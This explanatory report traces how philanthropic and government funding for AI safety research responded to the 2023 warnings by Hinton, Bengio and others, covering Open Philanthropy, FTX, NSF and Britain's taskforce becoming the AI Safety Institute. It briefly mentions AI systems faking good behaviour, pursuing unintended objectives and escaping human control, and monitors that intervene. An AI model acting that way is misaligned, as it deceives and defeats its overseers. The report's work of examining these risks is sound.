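# How government and philanthropic funding responded to leading researchers' warnings about AI risk

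## The 2023 warnings and how to judge whether money followed

In 2023 several leading machine learning researchers warned publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Funding for work on AI safety grew in the years that followed, though it is harder to say how much of that growth the warnings caused. Most of the new money came from funders who already believed the danger was real.

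The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists 2025 giving by eight philanthropic funders, which adds up to about $566 million. About $535 million of that came from five funders that were active before 2023. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $409 million.

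These numbers are rough. Manifund describes many of them as best guesses, and some money may appear in two rows. They also include training programmes and policy work, not just research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, and $85 million of Coefficient Giving's total came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. An organisation's age doesn't always show when its donors took up the subject. Longview Philanthropy dates from 2018, but it mostly advises wealthy people on where to give, and some of them may have become interested in AI risk only after 2023. The count excludes governments. For 2026, Manifund expects newer funders to matter more, chiefly the OpenAI Foundation, with $250 million.

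### The warnings, March to December 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week after GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, because they believed laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. Bengio signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but Hinton did not. Three weeks later the institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief with seven recommendations for governments.

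On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without weighing the effect on the company, which in his view had behaved responsibly. He was worried about convincing fake images and the loss of jobs, but his larger worry was how soon machines might become smarter than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He argued that scientists should not expand the technology further until they knew whether they could control it.

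The extinction statement followed on 30 May. In a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that many leading figures on the list, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had not signed the pause letter. But Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the extinction statement, and neither did any of Meta's leaders.

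In October, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) added proposals to their warnings. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and set out a programme of research and regulation to prevent it. The journal *Science* published the final version in May 2024, with 25 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner.

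Also in October, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the joint statement on 31 October in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement's 19 signatories believed AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. Hinton did not sign it; the website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him only under the later statements from Beijing and Venice. The British government's AI Safety Summit opened on 1 November. The UK government (2023) reported that governments there reached "a shared ambition to invest" in public testing and safety research.

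Together these public statements, from March to December, are the 2023 warnings.

### What the signatories asked of funders

The most famous of the warnings contained no request for money. Others did, and the requests grew more exact as the year went on.

| Text | Date | Whom the signatories or authors addressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | 22 March 2023 | AI developers, who were to work with policymakers | "robust public funding for technical AI safety research"; no amount |
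| Policy brief (Future of Life Institute) | 12 April 2023 | Governments | "a significant increase in public funding" for such research, and at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
| Extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | 30 May 2023 | Nobody in particular | No money |
| *Managing extreme AI risks* (Bengio and colleagues) | October 2023; *Science*, May 2024 | "major tech companies and public funders" | "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" |
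| Dialogue statement (Center for Human-Compatible AI) | 31 October 2023 | Leading AI developers, and government agencies | From developers, "a minimum spending commitment of one third of their AI R&D"; from agencies, funding for academic and non-profit research "in at least the same proportion" |

The extinction statement doesn't mention money, which fits its purpose. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers explain that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared the concern. A longer statement that included a budget would presumably have attracted fewer signatures. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted at the time that the statement didn't specify how to reduce the danger or whose job that was. Bengio had separately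 recommended more research on AI safety, both technical and political, in comments that the Center for AI Safety circulated before the statement. But the statement itself set no target for funders, so nobody can measure how far they complied with it.

The pause letter listed public funding sixth among seven measures for governing AI. The institute argued for it more fully in the April brief. It said that private investment in AI had reached nearly $100 billion in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide were working full time on making AI safe and aligned with human intentions, though it noted that 100 was probably a lower bound. The institute acknowledged that governments had paid for some safety and ethics research, but said this was mainly on narrow applications. None of the AI institutes set up by the US National Science Foundation was working specifically on large-scale risks from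 powerful systems. The brief proposed new money for three fields: alignment, or making systems act as people intend; robustness, or making critical systems work reliably in unexpected conditions; and interpretability, or understanding how opaque models reach their outputs.

The one-third request is the closest thing to a benchmark, but it is less precise than it sounds. To meet it, an agency with £90 million a year for AI research would need to spend at least £30 million on safety. Bengio and colleagues call that share "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning research that makes systems more powerful. But if the agency spent the other £60 million on capabilities, safety would get only half as much. With £30 million for safety, the two would be equal only if another £30 million went to something else.

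It is also unclear which research counts towards the third. The research problems in the paper include testing models for dangerous capabilities and detecting systems that fake good behaviour, which are clearly safety research. They also include reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and the request extends to "ethical use". A ministry could therefore reach a third mostly by funding work on fairness, with little work on catastrophic risks. The dialogue statement widened the category further by adding research on governance. Even so, everyone involved was asking for a very large change. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Publications are a poor measure of spending, but with so few publications, safety's share of spending could not plausibly have been close to a third.

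All these requests went to companies and governments. None of the signatories asked philanthropic foundations for a larger share of their giving, although foundations later supplied much of the money.

### Why money that came afterwards may have another cause

A grant made in 2024 came after the warnings but may not have been caused by them, because the same events could have moved both the scientists and the funders. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, Bengio said he signed because of an "unexpected acceleration" in AI and that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. Hinton had also revised his timescale because of the pace of progress. Ministers and donors could try ChatGPT for themselves, and some would have become alarmed, and some would have paid for research, even if Hinton had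 stayed at Google and said nothing.

Funding after the warnings should therefore be compared with what funders would have paid for without them. Policy evaluators call the difference additionality and call whatever would have happened anyway deadweight, as What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight* explains. Under the definition in the Northern Ireland Department of Finance's *Glossary*, an effect can be partly additional, for instance when a project goes ahead earlier or on a larger scale than it otherwise would. The warnings may have had this kind of effect. For example, a donor who already meant to spend $50 million on safety by 2030 might have spent it by 2025 because of the warnings.

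Evaluators cannot compare 2023 with a version of the year in which Hinton did not resign. For such single cases, *Magenta Book Annex A*, the UK government's guidance on evaluating policy, describes process tracing, in which evaluators set out how the supposed cause would have produced the outcome and then check whether the evidence fits that account. Five tests apply this method to a funding decision.

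One test is whether the funder decided to spend the money after the warning, since a decision may come months before its announcement. If a foundation announces a safety fund in July 2023 that its board approved in February, the warnings did not cause it. A later decision date proves much less, because every funding decision made from 2024 on passes this test.

*Did the funder name the warning as a reason?* If a minister tells parliament that the extinction statement persuaded her to open a safety laboratory, that is direct but not conclusive evidence. She may have made the decision on other grounds and cited famous scientists to justify it. A funder who cites no warning may still have been influenced by news coverage of one.

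One test is whether spending departed from its earlier trend, but the answer depends heavily on how the analyst draws that trend. A donor that gave $10 million, $20 million and $40 million in 2020, 2021 and 2022 and then $80 million in 2023 kept doubling its giving. But a straight line fitted to the first three figures predicts about $53 million for 2023, which makes the $80 million look like a jump of $27 million. Evaluators call this general approach interrupted time series analysis, and the UK government guidance lists it among its statistical methods. It works best with many observations. Most AI safety funders have only a few years of data, and one large grant can distort the trend.

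Another test is whether the purpose of the money changed. If a ministry set aside £50 million for medical chatbots and then spent it on testing whether AI models can help people build weapons, its total spending would stay the same. The trend test would miss the change if applied only to the whole AI budget.

Another test is whether the decision-maker was already convinced. A donor who had funded safety research every year since 2016 did not need Hinton's persuasion in 2023. This test needs the most care, because people who are already convinced can still give more when a subject becomes respectable or when ministers begin to take calls about it. Prior conviction therefore reduces the share of the money that the warnings can plausibly explain, but not to zero.

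The strongest evidence that a warning led to funding would be a funder with no history in the field that began funding it within weeks and gave the warning as the reason. The weakest would be a long-standing donor whose budget stayed on its earlier trend. Most of the money since 2023 falls between these two cases.

### Commitment, disbursement and redirected money

The tests can mislead if they mix commitments with disbursements. A commitment is money that a funder has announced or set aside, while a disbursement is money that named projects have been awarded or have received. Foreign-aid statisticians routinely separate the two and use stricter definitions than AI funders usually do. The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a written "firm obligation" backed by the necessary funds, a standard that many announcements about AI would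 fail. It defines a disbursement as the release of funds, whereas a published list of AI grants may show only that a grant has been awarded, with payment still to come.

The delay between commitments and disbursements matters most when judging whether the warnings caused the funding. Under the rules in the OECD's *ODA* (2024), a guide to aid figures, a multi-year commitment counts in full in the year the donor signs it, while disbursements count in the year the money is paid out. Suppose a government promises $100 million over five years in November 2023 and pays out $5 million in 2024. Someone counting commitments would see a large response to the warnings in 2023, while someone counting disbursements would see hardly any until 2025 or later. The OECD cautions against comparing the two within a single year because the payments may stem from commitments made in other years. A low disbursement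 figure for 2024 is therefore weak evidence that funders ignored the warnings, and part of a high figure for 2025 may come from decisions made before Hinton spoke.

Adding different kinds of funding figures together can also count the same money twice. This happens if a total includes both the $100 million promise and the grants the government later makes from it, or both one funder's gift to another and the grants the second funder makes with that money. Even a single funder's records can disagree. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving stated that it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, while its public database showed $324.3 million for its entire main AI fund.

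Redirected money is money that a funder announced for one purpose and later assigned to another. The leading example is Britain's £100 million AI fund, which the government shifted towards safety between April and November 2023. The warnings did not create money that a government had already promised, but they may be part of the reason for its new use. Redirected money therefore counts as a gain for safety research but not as new public spending.

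## Who funded safety research before May 2023

Before May 2023, a handful of philanthropic funders paid for most of the research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, apart from what AI companies spent on their own staff. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave far more than the rest. Much of the money came from a few people who made fortunes in software or cryptocurrency, so it rose and fell with the markets as well as with the donors' views about AI.

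### The philanthropic funders

Open Philanthropy mainly spends the money of Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. Stephen McAleese added up published grants and estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million for AI safety from 2017 into 2023. This was roughly $50 million a year and some 12% of everything it gave. Recipients included Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, two non-profits that study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. A little of the money went to doctoral students. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists four classes from 2019 to 2022, which together cost about $7.5 million.

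Open Philanthropy's giving was already growing. In its review of 2022, it reported more than $650 million in grants across all causes, its highest total until then, and a significant expansion of its longtermist work, which includes AI risk. But its assets had shrunk, and Open Philanthropy (2022) said that for this reason it would raise its giving to the charities that GiveWell recommends by $50 million that year instead of the $200 million it had projected. Those charities work mainly on global health, but the same fortune paid for AI safety. If the fortune recovered its value, Open Philanthropy could afford larger safety grants without changing its views on AI.

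The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with about $2 million, originally from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It holds little money of its own. Independent assessors judge applications and recommend grants, and donors, mainly Tallinn, pay for them. In one round in early 2022, the fund recommended $1.27 million for Redwood Research and $582,000 for a Language Model Safety Fund.

Tallinn's giving jumped well before the warnings. He reported $4.3 million in grants, mostly through the fund, in *jaan tallinn's 2020 philanthropy overview*, $22 million in *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*, and $23 million in *jaan tallinn's 2022 philanthropy overview*. These totals cover all causes. Tallinn had pledged to give each year at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This minimum was $14.4 million in 2021 and $19.9 million in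 2022. If ether's lowest price had doubled in 2023, the minimum would have doubled too, regardless of Hinton's warnings.

The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, makes much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *April 2023* that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The largest grants for AI included $316,000 to SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. The fund also made grants with little connection to AI, such as $200,000 to the founders of a forecasting website. McAleese estimates that about half of the $20 million it had spent since 2017 went to AI safety.

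The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, was a small organisation until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, gave it a large donation. The institute says the gift was unconditional and that part of it serves as an endowment. According to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, the institute's revenue rose from about $480,000 in 2020 to $549.5 million in 2021.

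The Future of Life Institute's total grants are a poor guide to its funding of AI safety research, because it also works on biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its accounts show net assets falling from $537 million to $11.6 million during 2022, after investment losses of $151 million and $373 million in grants to charitable organisations. Those grants exceed all the safety grants that McAleese counts from Open Philanthropy since 2017. In 2023 the institute's grants came to $9.9 million, so counting them all as safety research would make funding appear to surge in 2022 and collapse the next year. The institute's fellowships in Vitalik Buterin's name, for young researchers who study existential risks from AI, clearly do count, but they are a far smaller programme.

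Eric Schmidt's AI2050 programme, which supports a wider range of AI research, had also started by then.

### How the FTX collapse distorts the baseline

The FTX Future Fund was the newest of these funders and, for a few months, one of the largest. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. McAleese estimates that about $32 million of its grants between February and August went to AI safety, perhaps a fifth of the total.

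On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff resigned the same day and said they would probably be unable to honour their commitments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023). The bankruptcy process forced many recipients to return grants made after 1 August, so McAleese left those grants out. According to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*, FTX's new managers also looked into $6.5 million that the company had given to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

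Other funders were short of money too. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future. Bergal and colleagues calculate that it would have turned down 28% of its earlier grants under this standard. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. The warnings had not quickly eased its shortage. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, was far from sure but thought the new prominence of AI risk might still do so.

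FTX's collapse makes later growth in funding look larger than it was. Suppose funders gave $100 million to safety research in 2022, including FTX's $32 million, and the others gave the same $68 million in 2023. If giving returned to $100 million in 2024, it would have grown 47% since 2023 but not at all since 2022. Some of the later money may also have replaced grants FTX had promised, in which case donors were responding to its bankruptcy rather than to Hinton's resignation.

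Treating 2022 as a normal year would be just as wrong. The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months, and a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud in November 2023. It is safest to compare later giving with 2022 both with and without the FTX money, and to trust only the growth that appears in both comparisons.

### What McAleese counted

McAleese identified the AI safety grants in the funders' public databases and added them up by year. McAleese aimed to count only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and to exclude research on fairness, privacy, jobs or disinformation. The totals reflect safety research funding more closely than Manifund's figures for 2025 do, though the recipients still include some policy organisations, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

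| Funder | First year of grants | AI safety grants in McAleese's estimate | Median safety grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | about $336 million | $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | about $53 million | $100,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | about $32 million, February to August 2022 | no estimate |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017 | about $10 million | $25,000 |

Except for FTX's, these running totals include funding from after 2022, so they somewhat overstate funding before the warnings. This matters most for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave an unusually large amount in 2023. Adding the rows would also count some money twice, because Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, as Bergal and colleagues note. Even so, Open Philanthropy accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

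Its average safety grant, $1.67 million, was more than six times its median. A few very large grants therefore make up much of the total, which makes the yearly trend hard to interpret.

The databases leave out what companies spend on their own researchers. McAleese estimated this separately for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, by multiplying the number of safety staff by an average salary, then doubling the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For academic research that the philanthropic funders did not support, McAleese's best guess was $1 million a year, but the estimates ran from $220,000 to $64 million. The range is wide almost entirely because it is unclear how much ordinary university work on reliable or transparent AI should count as safety research. At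 the top of that range, academic spending would have exceeded Open Philanthropy's in an average year.

The baseline is therefore reasonably good for philanthropic grants and poor for everything else. Subtracting it from a later total that includes government or company funding would not measure growth.

### The donors who signed the extinction statement

Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin all signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety also lists as signatories Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy; the two chief executives of Longview Philanthropy; and Anthony Aguirre, who ran the Future of Life Institute. By then Moskovitz had been funding safety research for about six years and Tallinn for at least four, and Buterin had made his large gift two years earlier.

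All three donors were already convinced of the risk, and they had some influence on the signatories. Open Philanthropy and FTX both funded the center that collected the signatures, and grants from these donors had helped build the field in which many of the less famous signatories worked. Hinton and Bengio had their own reasons for speaking out, but they joined a cause that already had wealthy backers.

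The donors could still have given more because of the response. Moskovitz, for example, might have thought there were too few good researchers to fund until many professors put their names to the same concern. We can't tell from the donors' signatures whether this happened.

### A government programme that began before the warnings

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, had also decided to fund AI safety research before May 2023, together with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), appeared on 27 February, more than three weeks before the pause letter and two months before Hinton left Google. NSF briefed applicants on 5 April (NSF, 2023), and the first deadline was 26 May, four days before the extinction statement.

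NSF planned to spend $20 million on about nine projects a year, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. Each year, up to five projects could receive as much as $800,000 each, and up to four larger ones could receive as much as $1.5 million each. The $20 million includes $5 million that Open Philanthropy, already the field's main supporter, gave NSF to pass on to researchers, so up to a quarter of what looks like new government money was philanthropic. To keep the donors at a distance from the awards, NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal.

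A "learning-enabled system" is any system that uses machine learning, from a chatbot to a self-driving car. Michael Littman of NSF told Federal News Network that the aim was software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. NSF took its idea of safety from bridges and aircraft. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system, when it would hold, and how they would test it. The larger projects had to include experiments on a real system. NSF wanted work on rare and extreme events, on detecting abnormal behaviour, and on inspecting the internal logic of trained models. It also named a failure that worries alignment researchers in particular, a system "competently achieving unintended objectives". It excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a model more accurate, and research on defending systems against attackers.

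The first awards came to $10.9 million for 11 projects. Most of those that NSF describes concern physical machines or control systems. A team at Princeton would build a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when it is about to do something unsafe. Researchers at the University of Virginia would test self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios in which it might crash, then strengthen it. Virginia Tech and Berkeley would study power systems under unexpected conditions. Only two of the 11 projects were plainly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, would work on mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, would work on checking and enforcing safety limits in programs that generate sequences such as text. Some of the other projects' methods may carry over to more advanced systems,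 but much of the $10.9 million went to work that is safety research only in a broader sense than the signatories of the extinction statement had in mind.

The programme was decided on too early to be a response to the warnings. The decision to spend the money dates from February at the latest, and the talks with Open Philanthropy must have begun earlier still. Anyone who looked only at the date of the awards would probably credit them to the warnings, because NSF announced them after the extinction statement, the most famous warning of the year. Proposals were due just four days before the statement, which was too little time for NSF to judge them first. The announcement also sounded like an answer to the statement, since NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, called safety "paramount" to the responsible expansion of AI.

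At most, the warnings might explain why NSF made 11 awards instead of the planned nine and spent $0.9 million more than planned that year. Even that is doubtful, because NSF had described both planned figures as estimates from the start. People alarmed by Hinton or Bengio could have applied to the second round, which closed on 16 January 2024, but by then NSF had been planning to spend $10 million on it for almost eleven months.

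## Britain turns a £100 million AI fund towards safety, April to November 2023

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, mainly to build up the country's own AI capability and improve its public services. Hinton then left Google, and the extinction statement was published. By mid-June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was describing the whole sum as money for AI safety. He cited the warnings when he explained the new purpose. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. This is the best-documented case of the warnings affecting public money, although the government had promised the money before most of them were made.

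### What the money was for in April

The taskforce dates from the Integrated Review Refresh, a paper on foreign and security policy that the UK government (2023) published on 13 March, nine days before the date on the pause letter. Ministers had seen ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, and wanted Britain at the forefront. The taskforce, a group of experts from government and industry, would "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI systems like those behind the chatbots, and sovereign capability roughly means not having to rely on other countries for them. The passage on the taskforce mentions neither safety nor a sum of money.

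The UK government announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce would spend it on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" and expected to start the first pilots in public services within six months. Most of the press release was about growth. Ministers expected quicker diagnoses in hospitals and less paperwork for teachers, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption of these models could triple national productivity growth. The £100 million was separate from the about £900 million for computing, including a new supercomputer, that the government had announced in the Budget.

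Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said that under the April plan the taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of AI systems, because people and businesses would not adopt the technology unless they trusted it. Safety in this sense includes problems such as a hospital chatbot recommending the wrong dose. The extinction statement was about a different risk, that AI could kill people on the scale of a pandemic.

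Dragos Tudorache, who helped steer the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the pause letter. He is right about the timing, but the letter can't have been enough on its own, because a month after it ministers still put capability and public services first.

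### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

Some officials were worried before the prime minister had said much in public. LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reports Stuart Russell's complaint in mid-May that ministers favoured a light-touch approach even though civil servants had warned them of an existential threat.

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". But the three executives agreed to help the taskforce mainly with Sunak's ambitions for British capability and public services, and its work on safety came last. The same day Paul Scully, a technology minister, answered a written question in parliament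 about support for large language models. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still described the £100 million in the April terms, as funding for a taskforce "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability".

The best-known account of the meeting is TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). After polite talk about opportunities, Sunak surprised the executives by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that he asked them why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also persuaded each executive to let the government test new models before release.

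The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting, which weakens this as evidence that the statement influenced Sunak. A comment under *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, indicates that the organisers collected signatures before publication, so the executives could have signed by 24 May and Sunak's staff could have seen a copy. Alternatively, TIME's sources, looking back more than a year later, may have conflated two events that were less than a week apart.

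Sunak remembers the conversation differently. About two and a half years after the summit, he told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the podcast Tools and Weapons, that the executives had raised the risks with him. They said that the technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that he would have to deal with its dangers while in office. He said that he thought it over that night and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this," which led to the AI Safety Summit. In TIME's account, he invited the executives to the summit during the meeting, when by his own account he had not yet thought of it.

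Sunak had some reason to speak well of the companies, since he was advising both Microsoft and Anthropic by the time of the interview. He was also explaining the summit, not the £100 million. Still, the meeting is important in both accounts, and in Sunak's, neither the extinction statement nor Hinton or Bengio played any part.

### From the extinction statement to a new purpose

Within days of the extinction statement, Sunak shared it on Twitter with the comment "The government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them. He promised no money, but cited his meeting with the company heads as evidence that he was already working on the problem.

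His adviser Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who also chaired a government research agency, had been helping ministers with the taskforce since April. On 5 June he was more specific, saying that people could already use AI to design biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, as The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported. He distinguished these dangers from the existential risk that "the letter writers" had in mind, which would come from creating an intelligence greater than humans.

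On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) recast the £100 million as funding for AI safety. He said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers ranging from threats to freedom "through to the most extreme risks of all", and that leading on AI therefore also meant leading on AI safety. With the taskforce's £100 million, he said, Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He still promised better public services, but as a separate part of his strategy that he no longer connected with the taskforce.

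Six days later the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, concerned the same money as the April release but described a very different job for the taskforce.

| | Release of 24 April | Release of 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| Money | "Initial" £100 million | The same £100 million |
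| Main task | Build national capability and spread the use of AI | Lead research on AI safety |
| First work | Pilots in public services within six months | Safety research before the autumn summit |
| Planned spending | Infrastructure and public service procurement | No breakdown |
| Reason for safety work | Mainly to win the trust of the public and businesses | To identify and address the risks of AI, as well as to build confidence |

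In the New Statesman article *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, Hayward (2023) compared Sunak's June speech with the April release and found that the original emphasis had been "less on safety and more on building AI models to spur economic growth". Hayward also pointed out that Sunak had not proposed any new regulation. The government was paying for research on the dangers of AI while keeping its light-touch approach to the companies that built it.

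### From taskforce to institute

Earlier in 2023, before his appointment, Hogarth had written an article in the Financial Times magazine calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" and arguing that too little money went to safety. He had also invested in AI safety companies, and agreed to sell holdings that conflicted with the post.

When Hogarth arrived in June, the science and technology department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported on 7 September that its researchers now had more than 50 years of such experience between them. That day it changed its name from the Foundation Model Taskforce, and Hogarth described its mission as building a team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Its partners included ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the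 Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement three months earlier.

Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board, alongside the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. UKTN (2023) quoted him as saying that there had been "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public", including through safety research. Sunak had already announced the taskforce's change of purpose in June, so Bengio's appointment did not cause it. Emran Mian, a senior official in the department, told MPs on 8 November that officials had got to know Bengio through Hogarth's board (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Any influence Bengio had on the government before he joined the board probably came through his public warnings. The government later commissioned him to chair an international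 report on the science of AI risk, and AISI's *Fourth progress report* lists him among the institute's advisers during its first year.

Sunak made his fullest case for the new policy on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), which quoted the extinction statement in full. He stressed that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen, and told the public not to lose sleep over it for now. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act when so many of the biggest AI developers were themselves warning of the danger. He said that only the companies were testing their models, and that they should not be "marking their own homework", so he announced a permanent institute. He also announced another £100 million, but this was for using AI to find treatments for diseases, not for safety.

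AISI opened on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. Hogarth stayed on as chair and the advisory board moved with him, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. By then no organisation was responsible for the original idea of a sovereign language model. At a later hearing, the chair of a House of Lords committee remarked on the taskforce's "continual name changes" and asked what the government now thought about developing such a model, according to UK Parliament.

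### The critics and the government's reply

Many researchers and campaigners thought Sunak was focusing on the wrong dangers. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI "is already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation. Others suspected that talk of superintelligence suited the technology companies Sunak was courting, because it distracted from laws on existing harms. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* later argued that this had often happened in policy debates about AI.

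The critics gained a concrete example in September when the government, while expanding the taskforce, closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a public body that worked on how the state was already using algorithms, such as to predict welfare fraud. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quoted the board's interim chair, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University, who called Hogarth's concern with superhuman AI "a misleading framing". Lawrence argued that even people who accepted the idea still had to decide what regulation to introduce now. The department replied that the board's members had served fixed terms and that it would draw on a wider pool of experts. There is no sign that the taskforce took money from the centre, so the closure is better evidence of ministers' priorities than of a cut to pay for safety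 research.

The government mainly answered its critics by disputing their distinction between present harms and long-term risks. Mian told MPs that people had "massively oversold" the division between those worried about present harms and those worried about extinction, and that some supposedly long-term risks might arrive soon. Clifford counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk too. He said the institute's researchers had shown at the summit that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class.

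This answers the complaint that ministers ignored present harms altogether, but not the complaint about regulation, because testing a model for bias doesn't oblige its maker to remove the bias. Sunak argued in his defence that nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet understand. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill acknowledged the criticism but gave Sunak credit for trying to lead.

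### Other explanations for the change

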